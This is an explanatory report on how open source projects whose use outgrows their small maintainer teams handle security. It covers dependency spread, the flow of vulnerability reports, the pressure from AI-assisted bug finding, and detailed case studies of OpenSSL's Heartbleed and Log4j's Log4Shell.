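# Security in open source projects whose use outgrows their maintainers

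## What maintainers do and how use outgrows them

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, change and share its source code. Phones, cars, televisions and web servers all contain some. Companies that build on it usually pay nothing and sign no contract. Its maintainers may be a team at a large firm or one person working in their spare time. Some projects now run on millions of machines but still have only one to five maintainers. This affects security because maintainers have to review every change before it goes in and act on vulnerability reports from strangers.

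### Who may change the code

Anyone may copy an open source project and alter the copy, but changing the original requires permission. On GitHub, which hosts a large share of these projects, an outsider proposes a change by sending a pull request, which contains the edit and an explanation. GeoNode's *Contributing to Open Source on GitHub*, a guide for volunteers on a mapping project, defines contributors as people whose pull requests the project has merged and maintainers as people with write access to the code. A maintainer is therefore a person with the right to accept changes into a project and publish its releases, paid or not.

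To review a proposed change, a maintainer reads it, works out what else it affects, runs the tests, and then merges it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Reading someone else's code closely is slow, and automated tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Stricter projects require two people to approve each change, which is impossible for a project with one maintainer because nobody else has the authority to approve anything.

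Merged code reaches few users until a maintainer packages it as a numbered release and uploads it, usually to a public registry such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. The right to publish matters as much as the right to merge, because users install whatever is in the registry and rarely compare it with the source code.

### How a small library reaches millions of machines

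Most people never chose the open source code they run. It arrives as a dependency, which is software that another program needs to run. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, which are called transitive dependencies of the original program. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go* (Arafat, 2025) gives the example of a Java program whose developer lists eight packages. The build tool fetches those eight and everything they need, directly or indirectly, for a total of 127. Across 50 popular Java projects, Arafat found a mean of 5.4 direct and 74.9 transitive dependencies. For 50 JavaScript projects, the means were 30.9 and 52.8.

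Small libraries that do one routine job gain the most use through indirect dependencies. *zope.interface*, a Python library for defining how pieces of a program fit together, appears about 2.5 million times in the dependency trees of the 378,573 packages in *PyPitfall* (2025). That count includes repeats, since one package can depend on the library by several routes. Few people who run such a library have heard of it or its maintainer. Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security (2025), found that about half of the 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month had a single maintainer.

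Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 vulnerabilities in Java libraries to the projects that depended on the vulnerable versions. The median vulnerability reached nine projects, and the most widespread reached 4,386. The top 1% accounted for 38.6% of total exposure, so a shortage of maintainers does the most damage in a small number of libraries.

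### One report, from arrival to adoption

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to read, change or block something that should be out of reach. After someone finds one, the work passes through five stages: report, triage, fix, release and adoption.

People who find flaws may be users, paid researchers or, increasingly, people who run an AI model over other people's code. They spend time writing up the flaw and send the report through a private channel, because a public one would also alert attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, the two sides then keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maintainers prepare a fix. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists a maximum of 14 days on the mailing list that Linux distributors use, 45 days at the coordination centre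 CERT/CC, and 90 at Google.

Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who should fix it. OpenSSF advises maintainers to acknowledge a report within a day or two, then classify it as intended behaviour, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a real vulnerability. To do that, they usually have to reproduce what the reporter saw. According to an April 2026 post by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other server software, this takes hours to days per report, even if there turns out to be no problem. Large projects have a security team for this. In a project of one to five people, the maintainers do this work themselves, and many have no training for it. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers of projects with a published vulnerability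 and found that 51 had no security background.

Maintainers also have to write the fix, and they have to do it in private, because someone who reads the patch can often guess the flaw. OpenSSF warns that a patch seen by so few people may fail to fix the flaw, and that GitHub's private workspace for security fixes does not run a project's automatic tests. So a project may check its most sensitive changes less than its ordinary ones.

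To release the fix, a maintainer builds the new version, obtains a CVE (an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), agrees a severity score with the reporter and publishes a security advisory describing the flaw and its fix. CNCF's *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026), a guide for small projects, gives 90 days from the report as good practice for the whole process. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, describes the work in *The pressure* (2026) as verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the bug was introduced, writing the advisory, and keeping the reporter and the rest of the team informed throughout.

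None of this protects anybody until the people downstream, meaning everyone who packages, builds on or runs the code, install the new version. That takes time, and they are slow to do it. Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 cases in which a downstream project adopted a fixed Java release. In 85.3% of them, the project adopted the fix only after the vulnerability had appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, with a median delay of 88 days from that point. Projects that had configured Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing upgrades, to offer every new version took a median of 10.4 days from the release, against 110.6 days for projects with no trace of the tool. Well-run projects are probably more likely to switch it on, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. The dated cases are also fewer than 4% of the exposures the study started from and exclude projects that never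 upgraded, so the true delays may well be longer.

### The capacity gap

The same few people must find time for triage, fixes and releases. The capacity gap is the difference between the review and security work a project's use creates and the work its maintainers can do. Maintainers interviewed for *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) said that as a project becomes popular, more people ask questions, report bugs and send changes that need review. Popularity can also bring volunteers, but new volunteers take up maintainers' time before they save any, and the interviewees complained that contributions were often few or poor.

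A gradual gap builds over years while use spreads and the number of maintainers stays flat. The three most famous cases are all gradual: OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers found the Heartbleed bug in 2014; Log4j, a Java library for writing logs; and xz Utils, a set of compression tools. A sudden gap opens when a project becomes popular within weeks or months. One example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that began as a weekend project in November 2025. It is the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

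Lessons from one kind of project need care when applied to the other. A project with a gradual gap tends to have old code that changes slowly, and its users have had years to notice how few people maintain it. A salary for one long-serving maintainer might close much of the gap. After a sudden rise in use, the code is new and changes daily, the project may have no security procedure because nobody needed one a month earlier, and more strangers offer help than the maintainers can vet. Money helps less in this case, at least at first, because nobody outside the project knows the code well enough to be hired.

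Maintainers' work can also increase for reasons other than growth in use. curl has run on billions of devices for years. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its security team received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, as AI tools made flaws easier to find and reports easier to write. curl's use outgrew its maintainers gradually, but their security work increased as abruptly as it does in a newly popular project.

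### A queue in numbers

Suppose such a flood reaches a project with one maintainer who has 15 hours a week, and each report takes 6 hours from first reading to published advisory. Six hours is plausible, since Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in all. At the time, only about one report in twenty was a genuine vulnerability.

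At 6 hours per report, the maintainer can handle 2.5 reports in a 15-hour week. If an average of 2 arrive each week, the queue is stable because the maintainer can clear a busy week's backlog in quieter weeks. If 10 arrive, the queue grows by 7.5 a week. Tools that cut the handling time to 2 hours per report raise capacity to 7.5 reports a week, but the queue still grows by 2.5 a week.

| Reports arriving per week | Hours per report | Reports the maintainer can handle per week | Growth of the queue per week | Queue after ten weeks | Wait for a report that arrives then |
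|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | none | short | days |
| 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 30 weeks |
| 10 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | just over 3 weeks |

The wait for a report to be handled can outlast its embargo. While 10 reports arrive each week and each takes 6 hours, the wait grows by three weeks every week, so reports arriving after little more than a month will miss a 90-day deadline. With the faster tools, that point comes after about nine months. Keeping up would require handling each report in an hour and a half, or adding three maintainers who work 15 hours a week each at the old pace.

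Real maintainers do not work through reports in strict order. They look for the dangerous ones first and can sometimes dismiss a bad one in minutes, so the example is too pessimistic. But it also allots all 15 hours to security, which is too optimistic. Even in the stable case, reports take 12 of those hours, leaving 3 for reviewing everybody's code, answering questions and writing anything new.

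The public record for 2026 partly fits this picture. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet in a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws to vendors, the yearly median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. That median covers only flaws that were fixed, so a growing number of neglected reports would not change it. Another of their counts does show many unfixed reports. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, 5 to 26% led to a fix, compared with 58 to 94% in programmes that sent a smaller, curated set. The programmes also differed in their targets and in the quality and age of their reports, and the fix rate for bulk reports was already low before AI-assisted discovery, so the way reports were sent cannot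 explain the whole difference.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) proposes measuring accepted fixes per maintainer-hour instead of candidate flaws per dollar. This suits projects whose use has outgrown their maintainers. By this measure, one verified flaw with a working patch is worth more than ten unverified findings.

### Four points of failure

A shortage of maintainers' time can do harm at four points, and a project that is sound at three of them may still fail at the fourth.

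Pre-merge review fails when a maintainer merges a flaw that a careful second reader would have caught. More time for review helps, but reviewers with plenty of time also miss flaws, and it is seldom possible to prove from a single bug that a second reader would have caught it.

Projects also need to control who becomes a maintainer, because anyone with the right to merge and publish can bypass review. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes two opposite traditions. In the early npm community, people shared publishing rights freely, and a popular 2013 blog post by the developer Felix Geisendörfer recommended giving commit access to anyone who sent a pull request, to relieve lone maintainers. Debian, one of the oldest open source projects still active, is much stricter. Candidates have to study its manual, work with a mentor and prove who they are to an existing maintainer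 face to face. Sharing access freely helps tired maintainers, but it also helps attackers. Dominic Tarr, an npm developer who handed a package to a stranger who had malicious intent, recalled that the stranger had seemed to be trying to help.

Speed of response covers everything from the arrival of a report to the release of a fix. Because of the queue, a project with excellent code and trustworthy maintainers can still leave a known vulnerability open for months.

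Maintainers mostly can't control when users adopt a fix. Slow adoption leaves users exposed just as a slow fix does, but Hasan and colleagues dated each step and could tell the two apart. Of 593 vulnerabilities with complete dates, 106 entered the public database before any fixed release existed. Users could only wait, typically about eight weeks for high-severity flaws. The other 82% already had a fixed version when they entered the database, so any further delay was downstream. Few downstream users seem to have upgraded because of the vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 upgrades by hand and found that only 7% of the accompanying requests mentioned it; the rest were routine updates that happened to include the fix.

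## OpenSSL and the Heartbleed bug, 2014

OpenSSL is a library for encrypting traffic between computers. It implements TLS, the protocol that protects https web pages, and mail servers, VPNs and phones also use it. On 7 April 2014 the project announced a bug, soon known as Heartbleed, that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. It became the standard example of a project's use gradually outgrowing its maintainers.

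### The project before April 2014

OpenSSL began in December 1998 as a continuation of SSLeay, a library whose two developers had left for paid jobs. It grew from about 39,000 statements of code in its first version to about 100,000 in version 1.0.1, which introduced Heartbleed, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). By 2014 the web servers Apache and Nginx, which both relied on OpenSSL, together held about two-thirds of the market. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) points out that this share overstates how many secure sites were exposed, since some ran older versions or handled encryption on separate equipment.

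Stephen Henson, a British programmer, made about 60% of the changes to OpenSSL's code, approved most of the rest, and was the only team member without another job. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for the project, said it needed half a dozen full-time people instead of one, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Walden counts no full-time developers, probably because Henson lived on contract work and had no salary.

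The OpenSSL Software Foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, enough for some 20 hours of a good programmer's time, according to an essay in ACM Queue. That estimate leaves out the foundation's main income, which came from contracts at $250 an hour, though the foundation never took in more than $1 million in a year. Most customers paid for something specific, such as a new feature, a version for an unusual machine, or validation under FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic software. Hardly anyone paid for code review or release management. Steve Marquess, the foundation's president, thought the FIPS work did nothing for the quality of OpenSSL and took scarce hours away from it.

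The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on because no qualified developer was free. More money would have helped only if it had let people leave other jobs or had paid newcomers while they learned the code.

By April 2014, maintenance had fallen behind. OpenSSL had almost 1,500 open issues, some of them years old. It had no written policy for handling vulnerabilities and no release plan, and it was still supporting a version from 2005.

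### A missing length check

The heartbeat extension to TLS lets a computer check whether the other end of an open encrypted connection is still there by sending a short message, which the other end sends back. A heartbeat message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of its content, the content, and random padding.

In a normal exchange, a browser might send the word "hello" and state a length of five bytes. The server would store the message in memory, copy five bytes from where the content started, and return them. An attacker could instead send one byte and state a length of 65,535. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the size of the message it had received, and C, the language it is written in, does not check this automatically. The server would therefore copy the single byte and the next 65,534 bytes of its memory, and send them all back.

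Each heartbeat message stated its length in two bytes, which limited each reply to about 64 kilobytes, but the attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. The leaked memory often held nothing useful, but sometimes it held passwords or the private key with which the site proves its identity. The fix was a few lines of code that discard any heartbeat message whose stated length is greater than its actual content.

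Robin Seggelmann, a German developer who had co-written the heartbeat standard, submitted the change. He revised it several times before Henson approved it, close to midnight on 31 December 2011. Version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, included the heartbeat feature and turned it on by default. The feature's designers had meant it mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS that internet calls use, and ordinary websites did not need it. Administrators had to recompile the library to turn it off.

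Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the bug on 21 March 2014, nearly 27 months after Henson had approved it. Google patched its own servers and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The Finnish firm Codenomicon found the same bug independently a day later. OpenSSL released the fix on 7 April, six days after Google's report, so its response was not slow.

CloudFlare, Akamai and Facebook knew about Heartbleed before it was made public, while Red Hat and Debian, which package OpenSSL for large numbers of servers, had less than 24 hours' notice. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned about it at the same time as attackers did. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that poor coordination of the embargo delayed patching.

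### How quickly websites recovered

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of https sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. They had to estimate because hardly anyone had recorded which servers supported the heartbeat before the announcement. Two days after disclosure, 60% of these sites still supported the extension, and 91% of those ran server software that relied on OpenSSL, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from an earlier survey of support for two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had added in the same release as the heartbeat. In that survey, 32.6% of sites supported those versions, and 72.7% of these ran affected server software. Among the 100 most popular sites, at least 44 had been vulnerable.

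From 9 April, researchers scanned for vulnerable servers by sending heartbeat messages with no content and a stated length of zero. Vulnerable servers replied with random padding that contained no private data, and patched servers ignored the messages. A bug in the scanner made it miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, so the true figures are slightly higher than the published ones.

Only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable 22 hours after disclosure, and none after 48. Among the top million, about 11% of https sites were still vulnerable at 48 hours, so between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites had already dealt with the problem. This response was far quicker than that of the Java projects Hasan and colleagues studied. Progress then slowed, with most of the remaining repairs made within two weeks, and 3.1% of the https sites were still vulnerable on 4 June.

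An attacker who had already copied a site's private key could still impersonate the site after its operator installed the new version. The operator therefore also had to generate a new key, obtain a new certificate (the document that ties a key to a site's name) and revoke the old one. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched a month later but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that had, 14% kept the same private key, which gave no protection if the key had been stolen. Only about 9% of the originally vulnerable sites therefore had a new key by the end of the month.

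These were the slower operators, because the quickest had patched before the first scan. A second study, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), also found that most operators had not finished the repair. Three weeks after disclosure, over 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked.

Durumeric and colleagues also looked for attacks in recorded traffic from three research networks and one decoy server. They found none before the announcement, although the recordings covered only some periods. The first attempt they found came 21 and a half hours after it. To test whether personal warnings would help, they randomly divided the contacts responsible for unpatched servers into two groups and emailed one group first. After eight days, 39.5% of that group had begun to patch, against 26.8% of the group not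 yet emailed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed. They had usually left servers unpatched because somebody else controlled them or because their own scans had missed them.

### What changed at OpenSSL

In the week after the announcement, about 200 people donated a total of roughly $9,000. Larger sums came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund the Linux Foundation set up with technology companies that April. It paid two people to work on OpenSSL full time for three years and commissioned a security audit, according to OpenSSL (2023). Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them full-time. The team met in person for the first time late that year and drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy.

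Walden measured the effect using the project's code repository, its list of vulnerabilities and an interview with Rich Salz, a developer who joined shortly after Heartbleed. For the monthly figures he used regression discontinuity, which fits one line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after it, then treats the jump between the lines as the effect of the event. This assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued.

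| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (recorded changes) per month | about 46 | about 169 |
| People writing code per month | about 7 | about 21 |
| Statements of code | about 113,000 | about 101,000 after the 2015 clean-up |
| Unit tests | 42 in version 1.0.1 | 152 in version 1.1.1 |
| Review rule | none in writing | approval by two maintainers from 2017 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 in 2017–2019 |

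The project also published end-of-life dates for its versions and began to run its tests automatically on every change. The number of people who had ever contributed code rose from 51 to more than 550, though 331 of the later contributors made only one commit. Walden attributes the surge of vulnerabilities in 2014–2016 to people finally looking for them. The age of the code supports this explanation, since 86 of the 91 flaws found in those years were in code written before Heartbleed.

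Automated testing seems to have found more vulnerabilities than the paid audit did. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it misbehaves, found all sixteen of the published vulnerabilities that have a recorded discovery method, while only one published vulnerability is credited to the auditors.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from money. Publicity, salaries, new volunteers and the move to GitHub all arrived within months of each other, and Walden had no similar project without a crisis to compare with. He also chose February 2015 as the starting date for the code changes partly by looking at the graphs, which makes the method likely to find a jump there, though the project's blog confirms that it reformatted the whole code base that month. Walden warns against generalising from one project, and OpenSSL was an unusual one, since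 few neglected libraries get this much attention even when they have a serious flaw.

### The forks

Some developers thought OpenSSL was beyond repair and started forks, separate projects that begin from a copy of its code. The OpenBSD project, which develops a security-focused operating system, created LibreSSL to improve the quality of the code. Its developers deleted about 90,000 lines of code in a week. Google created BoringSSL for Android and Chrome.

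Both forks began by removing old algorithms and support for outdated machines, which left their maintainers with less code to review. OpenSSL also removed some old code. Walden found 126 commits in the 25 months after Heartbleed that only deleted files. They removed 315 files, including support for insecure old protocols. OpenSSL's code stopped shrinking in 2016, when the project began to add new features such as TLS 1.3.

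A fork protects only those who switch to it. Google could move its own products to BoringSSL, but most operators had OpenSSL as a dependency of their web server or operating system. Five years after Heartbleed, OpenSSL was still the most common TLS library on public web servers, so repairing it reached far more people than either fork could. Forks also duplicate work. When someone finds a flaw in code that all three projects share, the maintainers of each have to check whether it affects them and, if so, publish their own fix.

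### Staff, money and old flaws in 2025 and 2026

The Core Infrastructure Initiative's money was temporary, so OpenSSL needed another source of income. Since 2020 it has mainly sold support contracts. In 2023 just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time consultants. Two organisations now support the project. The commercial one, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026), reported 21 staff in 2025 and no income from donations or sponsorship. The non-profit OpenSSL Foundation (2024) pays its staff with the help of sponsors such as Bloomberg and Microsoft.

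According to OpenSSL's contributor statistics, the two organisations together made half of the project's 4,555 commits in 2025 and did 72% of the reviews. The project recorded about 2.5 reviews per commit, which fits a rule of two approvals. Four people did 59% of all reviews, so the project still depends on a small group, though a larger one than in 2014. Volunteers without company backing wrote a fifth of the commits but did only 2% of the reviews.

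Support contracts also affect who gets fixes. In September 2026 OpenSSL repaired a flaw in DTLS that it rated High, the second-worst level on its scale. According to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026), only customers with a premium contract received the fixed versions of three older branches. One of these, 3.0, had lost public support three weeks earlier. Part of OpenSSL's income comes from users who are slow to upgrade, and users who neither upgrade nor pay remain exposed.

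Since 2025, AI systems have been finding flaws in OpenSSL that people had missed for decades. The security company AISLE started running its system on the code in August 2025, and in January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws, all of which AISLE had reported. Some dated back to 1998, according to TechRadar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* quotes Tomáš Mráz of the OpenSSL Foundation praising the quality of the reports. AISLE also found five of the seven flaws fixed in April. In June, OpenSSL patched 18 more, one of which could allow remote code execution. A researcher at the firm Calif found that flaw with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI*.

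The September release fixed about a dozen vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*), and version 4.1.1 fixed another 16 on 1 December (Linuxiac, 2026, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*). That makes about 65 in one year, compared with 22 in 2017–2019 combined. OpenSSL credits the people who find flaws but does not usually state their methods, so it is unclear how many of the autumn's flaws were found with AI.

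Some people and companies that find vulnerabilities now do part of the maintainers' work. AISLE says it found 20 vulnerabilities across three releases and that OpenSSL accepted fixes from its system for ten of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, the official list for one of its branches, shows eight low-severity flaws published in November 2026, and in three cases the finder also wrote the fix. The list also shows that OpenSSL saves effort by not issuing a release immediately for minor flaws. OpenSSL published these eight on 10 and 17 November, but users of version 4.1 had to wait until 1 December for a release with the fixes.

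### Whether underfunding caused the bug

Many people concluded in 2014 that OpenSSL had the bug because nobody paid for its upkeep. Durumeric and colleagues mention the project's negligible support and think a code review would likely have found the flaw. But Henson did review the change, which went through several revisions, and its author knew the heartbeat standard as well as anyone. The argument must therefore be that a less overworked reviewer, or a second one, would have noticed the missing check. That is plausible, because the mistake is simple once someone points it out. Marquess replied that large companies, government agencies and academics who specialised in finding OpenSSL flaws had access to the same code for two years, and none of them reported the bug until Google did.

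The case is stronger for testing. Walden found that OpenSSL's commit messages stopped mentioning fixes prompted by Coverity, a tool that scans code for mistakes, after January 2009 and didn't mention them again until May 2014. The heartbeat code was added during that gap. Coverity might have missed the bug anyway, since scanning tools of the time had trouble with bugs of this kind. Fuzzing combined with a memory checker could have caught it, but nobody was paying for the time needed to set that up.

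Well-funded software has such bugs too. In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw called "goto fail", in which a repeated line in its own encryption code made iPhones and Macs skip a check on a server's identity. OpenSSL itself is a better comparison, because the project later had money. Five of the 16 flaws in the December 2026 release were in its code for QUIC, a newer transport protocol that OpenSSL added years after Heartbleed, when it had paid developers and a rule requiring two approvals. All five were of low severity, but some were the same general kind of memory error as Heartbleed. The DTLS flaw from September 2026 could also send the contents of memory to the other side of a connection. It affected every earlier release of version 1.0.2, which first came out in January 2015, so it went unfixed for more than eleven years, through two audits.

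Underfunding probably did not cause the Heartbleed mistake itself. It better explains why so many mistakes had piled up, since paid developers and new volunteers fixed 86 old flaws in three years. They still missed some that dated back to 1998, which suggests that finding flaws depended on search methods as well as hours worked.

More maintainers might have helped most with the decision to turn the heartbeat on by default. OpenSSL enabled it for every website, although almost none needed it. If it had been off by default, the bug would have exposed only the few programs that turned it on. A maintainer with time to ask who would use the feature might have left it off, even without noticing the missing check.

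## Log4j and the Log4Shell flaw, 2021

Log4j is software that Java programs use to record their own activity. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, soon called Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a line of text. As with OpenSSL, use of Log4j had gradually outgrown its maintainers, leaving a few volunteers to look after code that had spread into much of the world's business software. Log4Shell was harder to fix than Heartbleed because many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j.

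### Why so much Java software contains Log4j

Nearly every server program keeps a log, which developers use to diagnose failures, banks keep for their auditors, and online shops use to track security incidents. Few companies write their own logging code because it gives them no advantage over competitors. Log4j, a Java logging library, was free and easy to use, and after its first public release in 2001 developers built it into thousands of other packages.

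Volunteers maintain Log4j within the Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that hosts more than 350 open source projects. The foundation supplies rules, technical infrastructure and a security team, but it does not pay Log4j's developers, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Log4j*.

Before the flaw became public, Log4j did not stand out as critical. It was only the 252nd most downloaded component between August and November 2021, with 28.6 million downloads, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Apache Software Foundation admits that earlier attempts to list the most important open source projects had missed it.

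### How a logged message could run code

Log4j has a feature called lookups, which replaces specially formatted expressions in a text with their values. A developer can use a lookup to add the machine's name to every log entry without writing code for it.

One kind of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a part of Java, older than Log4j, that fetches objects by name. The name can point to another computer, and in some circumstances Java will load and run code that the other computer supplies.

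Log4j carried out lookups both in its configuration, which an administrator writes, and in the messages it logged, which often contain text from strangers. An attacker could type an expression naming their own server into a search box, a username field or a Minecraft chat. When the program logged that text, Log4j would contact the attacker's server, fetch the code there and run it. This remote code execution required no password and no action by the victim. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 10.0, its highest severity score.

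Heartbleed was a missing check, whereas Log4Shell, according to the Apache Software Foundation, came from combining features that all worked as their designers intended. Tools that look for coding mistakes therefore had little to find. SC Media's *Apache head* reported that the foundation's president, David Nalley, told a US Senate committee in February 2022 that no automated tool on the market would have caught the flaw.

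### A patch accepted in a day

The JNDI lookup began with a request from a user, Woonsan Ko, to the Log4j mailing list on 17 July 2013. Ko wanted a separate log file for each application on a web server. A competing library, logback, could use JNDI to choose the file, but Log4j could not. Ralph Goers, one of the maintainers, replied the same day that this "should be easy to do" and invited Ko to send a patch (*Lookup support for JNDI resources?*, Ko, 2013). Ko attached one to the project's issue tracker, and the maintainers reviewed it and merged it on 18 July for a test version of Log4j 2.

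The patch was therefore reviewed within a day or so. In the tracker entry, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko asked for lookups "in the configuration". A reviewer thinking only of that use would have expected an administrator to control the text. To see the danger, the reviewer had to know that lookups also worked in logged messages and that JNDI could load code from an untrusted server. The Apache Software Foundation says that in 2013 few people knew JNDI could be combined with other software in this way.

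Maintainers returned to the feature at least twice before 2021. A user pointed out that the configuration manual did not mention JNDI lookups (Baligand, *In page "Configuration", section "Property Substitution", add "jndi" context*), and the project added them to the manual for version 2.6. For the same version, the maintainer Matt Sicker dealt with a bug in the lookup code (*JndiLookup mindlessly casts to String and should use String.valueOf()*). These changes concerned convenience and correctness, and neither prompted anyone to ask who might supply the text.

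At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers showed how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups. They recommended against exactly what Log4j was doing, but the Apache Software Foundation says the recommendation never reached the maintainers. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw*, Daniel Stenberg of curl criticized the project for needing an outsider to make it aware of the problem.

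### From private report to public fix

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, eventually found the flaw by reading the code. On 24 November 2021, Chen emailed Apache a description of the problem, the location of the vulnerable code and a working demonstration.

Apache judged an embargo impractical for a library with so many users. On 29 and 30 November, two pull requests with parts of the fix appeared on GitHub, where anyone could read them and the discussion. The earliest known use of the flaw came on 1 and 2 December. One technology company that saw it thought it looked like someone testing Chen's demonstration. The maintainers merged the fix on 5 December and the next day tagged a release candidate, a trial version for checking before the official release. They did not publish a security advisory with it.

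On 9 December Chen wrote again to say that someone had posted about the flaw on WeChat and that security groups were discussing the details. Chen promised to keep quiet until the official release and added, "Please hurry up." The post, by the Chinese security firm BoundaryX, analysed the release candidate. The Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the firm, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw by reading the release candidate, but could not confirm this. Apache brought the release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, followed by three more versions.

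| Version | What it fixed | Date the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Running code through a logged message (Log4Shell) | 9 December |
| 2.16.0 | A second way to run code remotely | 14 December |
| 2.17.0 | A way to make a program stop responding | 18 December |
| 2.17.1 | Running code after altering the logging configuration | 28 December |

Log4j needed more than one release partly because the first fix was incomplete. It stopped Log4j carrying out lookups in messages by default and restricted the servers JNDI could contact, but it left JNDI switched on. The day after the release, a Saturday, Goers wrote the change recorded in *LOG4J2-3208* (Goers, 2021), which turned JNDI off by default. The other reason was the sudden attention to the code. Christian Grobmeier, a member of the logging team, told The Record in *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*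 that many new people were reading it, and that some of what they found was unrelated to Log4Shell.

The maintainers might have removed the feature earlier if they had been freer to break backward compatibility. SegmentFault reported that on 11 December another member, Volkan Yazıcı, tweeted that people were attacking the unpaid maintainers over a feature the maintainers disliked and had kept for backward compatibility. Like OpenSSL's heartbeat, the feature was on for everyone, though few users needed it.

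The people doing this work had other jobs. Gary Gregory, who had worked on Log4j for nearly a decade, was a full-time engineer at Rocket Software and told Bloomberg that he wrote open source software for free because he enjoyed it. Grobmeier said the team had put their families aside and worked all weekend. In GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, he recalls that some of them stopped sleeping and they felt they had to fix the problem within days or close the project.

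The maintainers' tools slowed each release. In December 2021 they built Log4j on their own computers and signed the releases by hand, a process only a few of them understood. A full build took hours, and an unreliable test could fail near the end and force them to start again, according to *Lessons from Log4Shell* by Piotr Karwasz, who now heads Apache's logging projects. This was a heavy burden on volunteers who published four releases in 19 days.

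### What the Review Board concluded

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents the way accident investigators study crashes, and Log4j was its first case. The Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals and published its report in July 2022.

One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, about a year's work for sixteen people. Many organisations spent weeks or months on such work, which delayed other tasks, including fixing other vulnerabilities. Those that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. Some groups the Board interviewed were using software bills of materials, lists of the components in a program, but none had found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them.

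Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, and criminals used it to install ransomware in early 2022. But by the end of its review, the Board had learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It was cautious about this finding because nobody kept a central record of break-ins and many organisations did not look for them. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

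The Board also concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for one. Apache's developers agreed that an extensive code audit might have found it. But in early 2022 Grobmeier told The Record that a better-funded team would not necessarily have caught it. He later told GitHub that if its security training had existed five years earlier, Log4Shell might never have happened. GitHub was promoting that training, so the remark deserves some caution.

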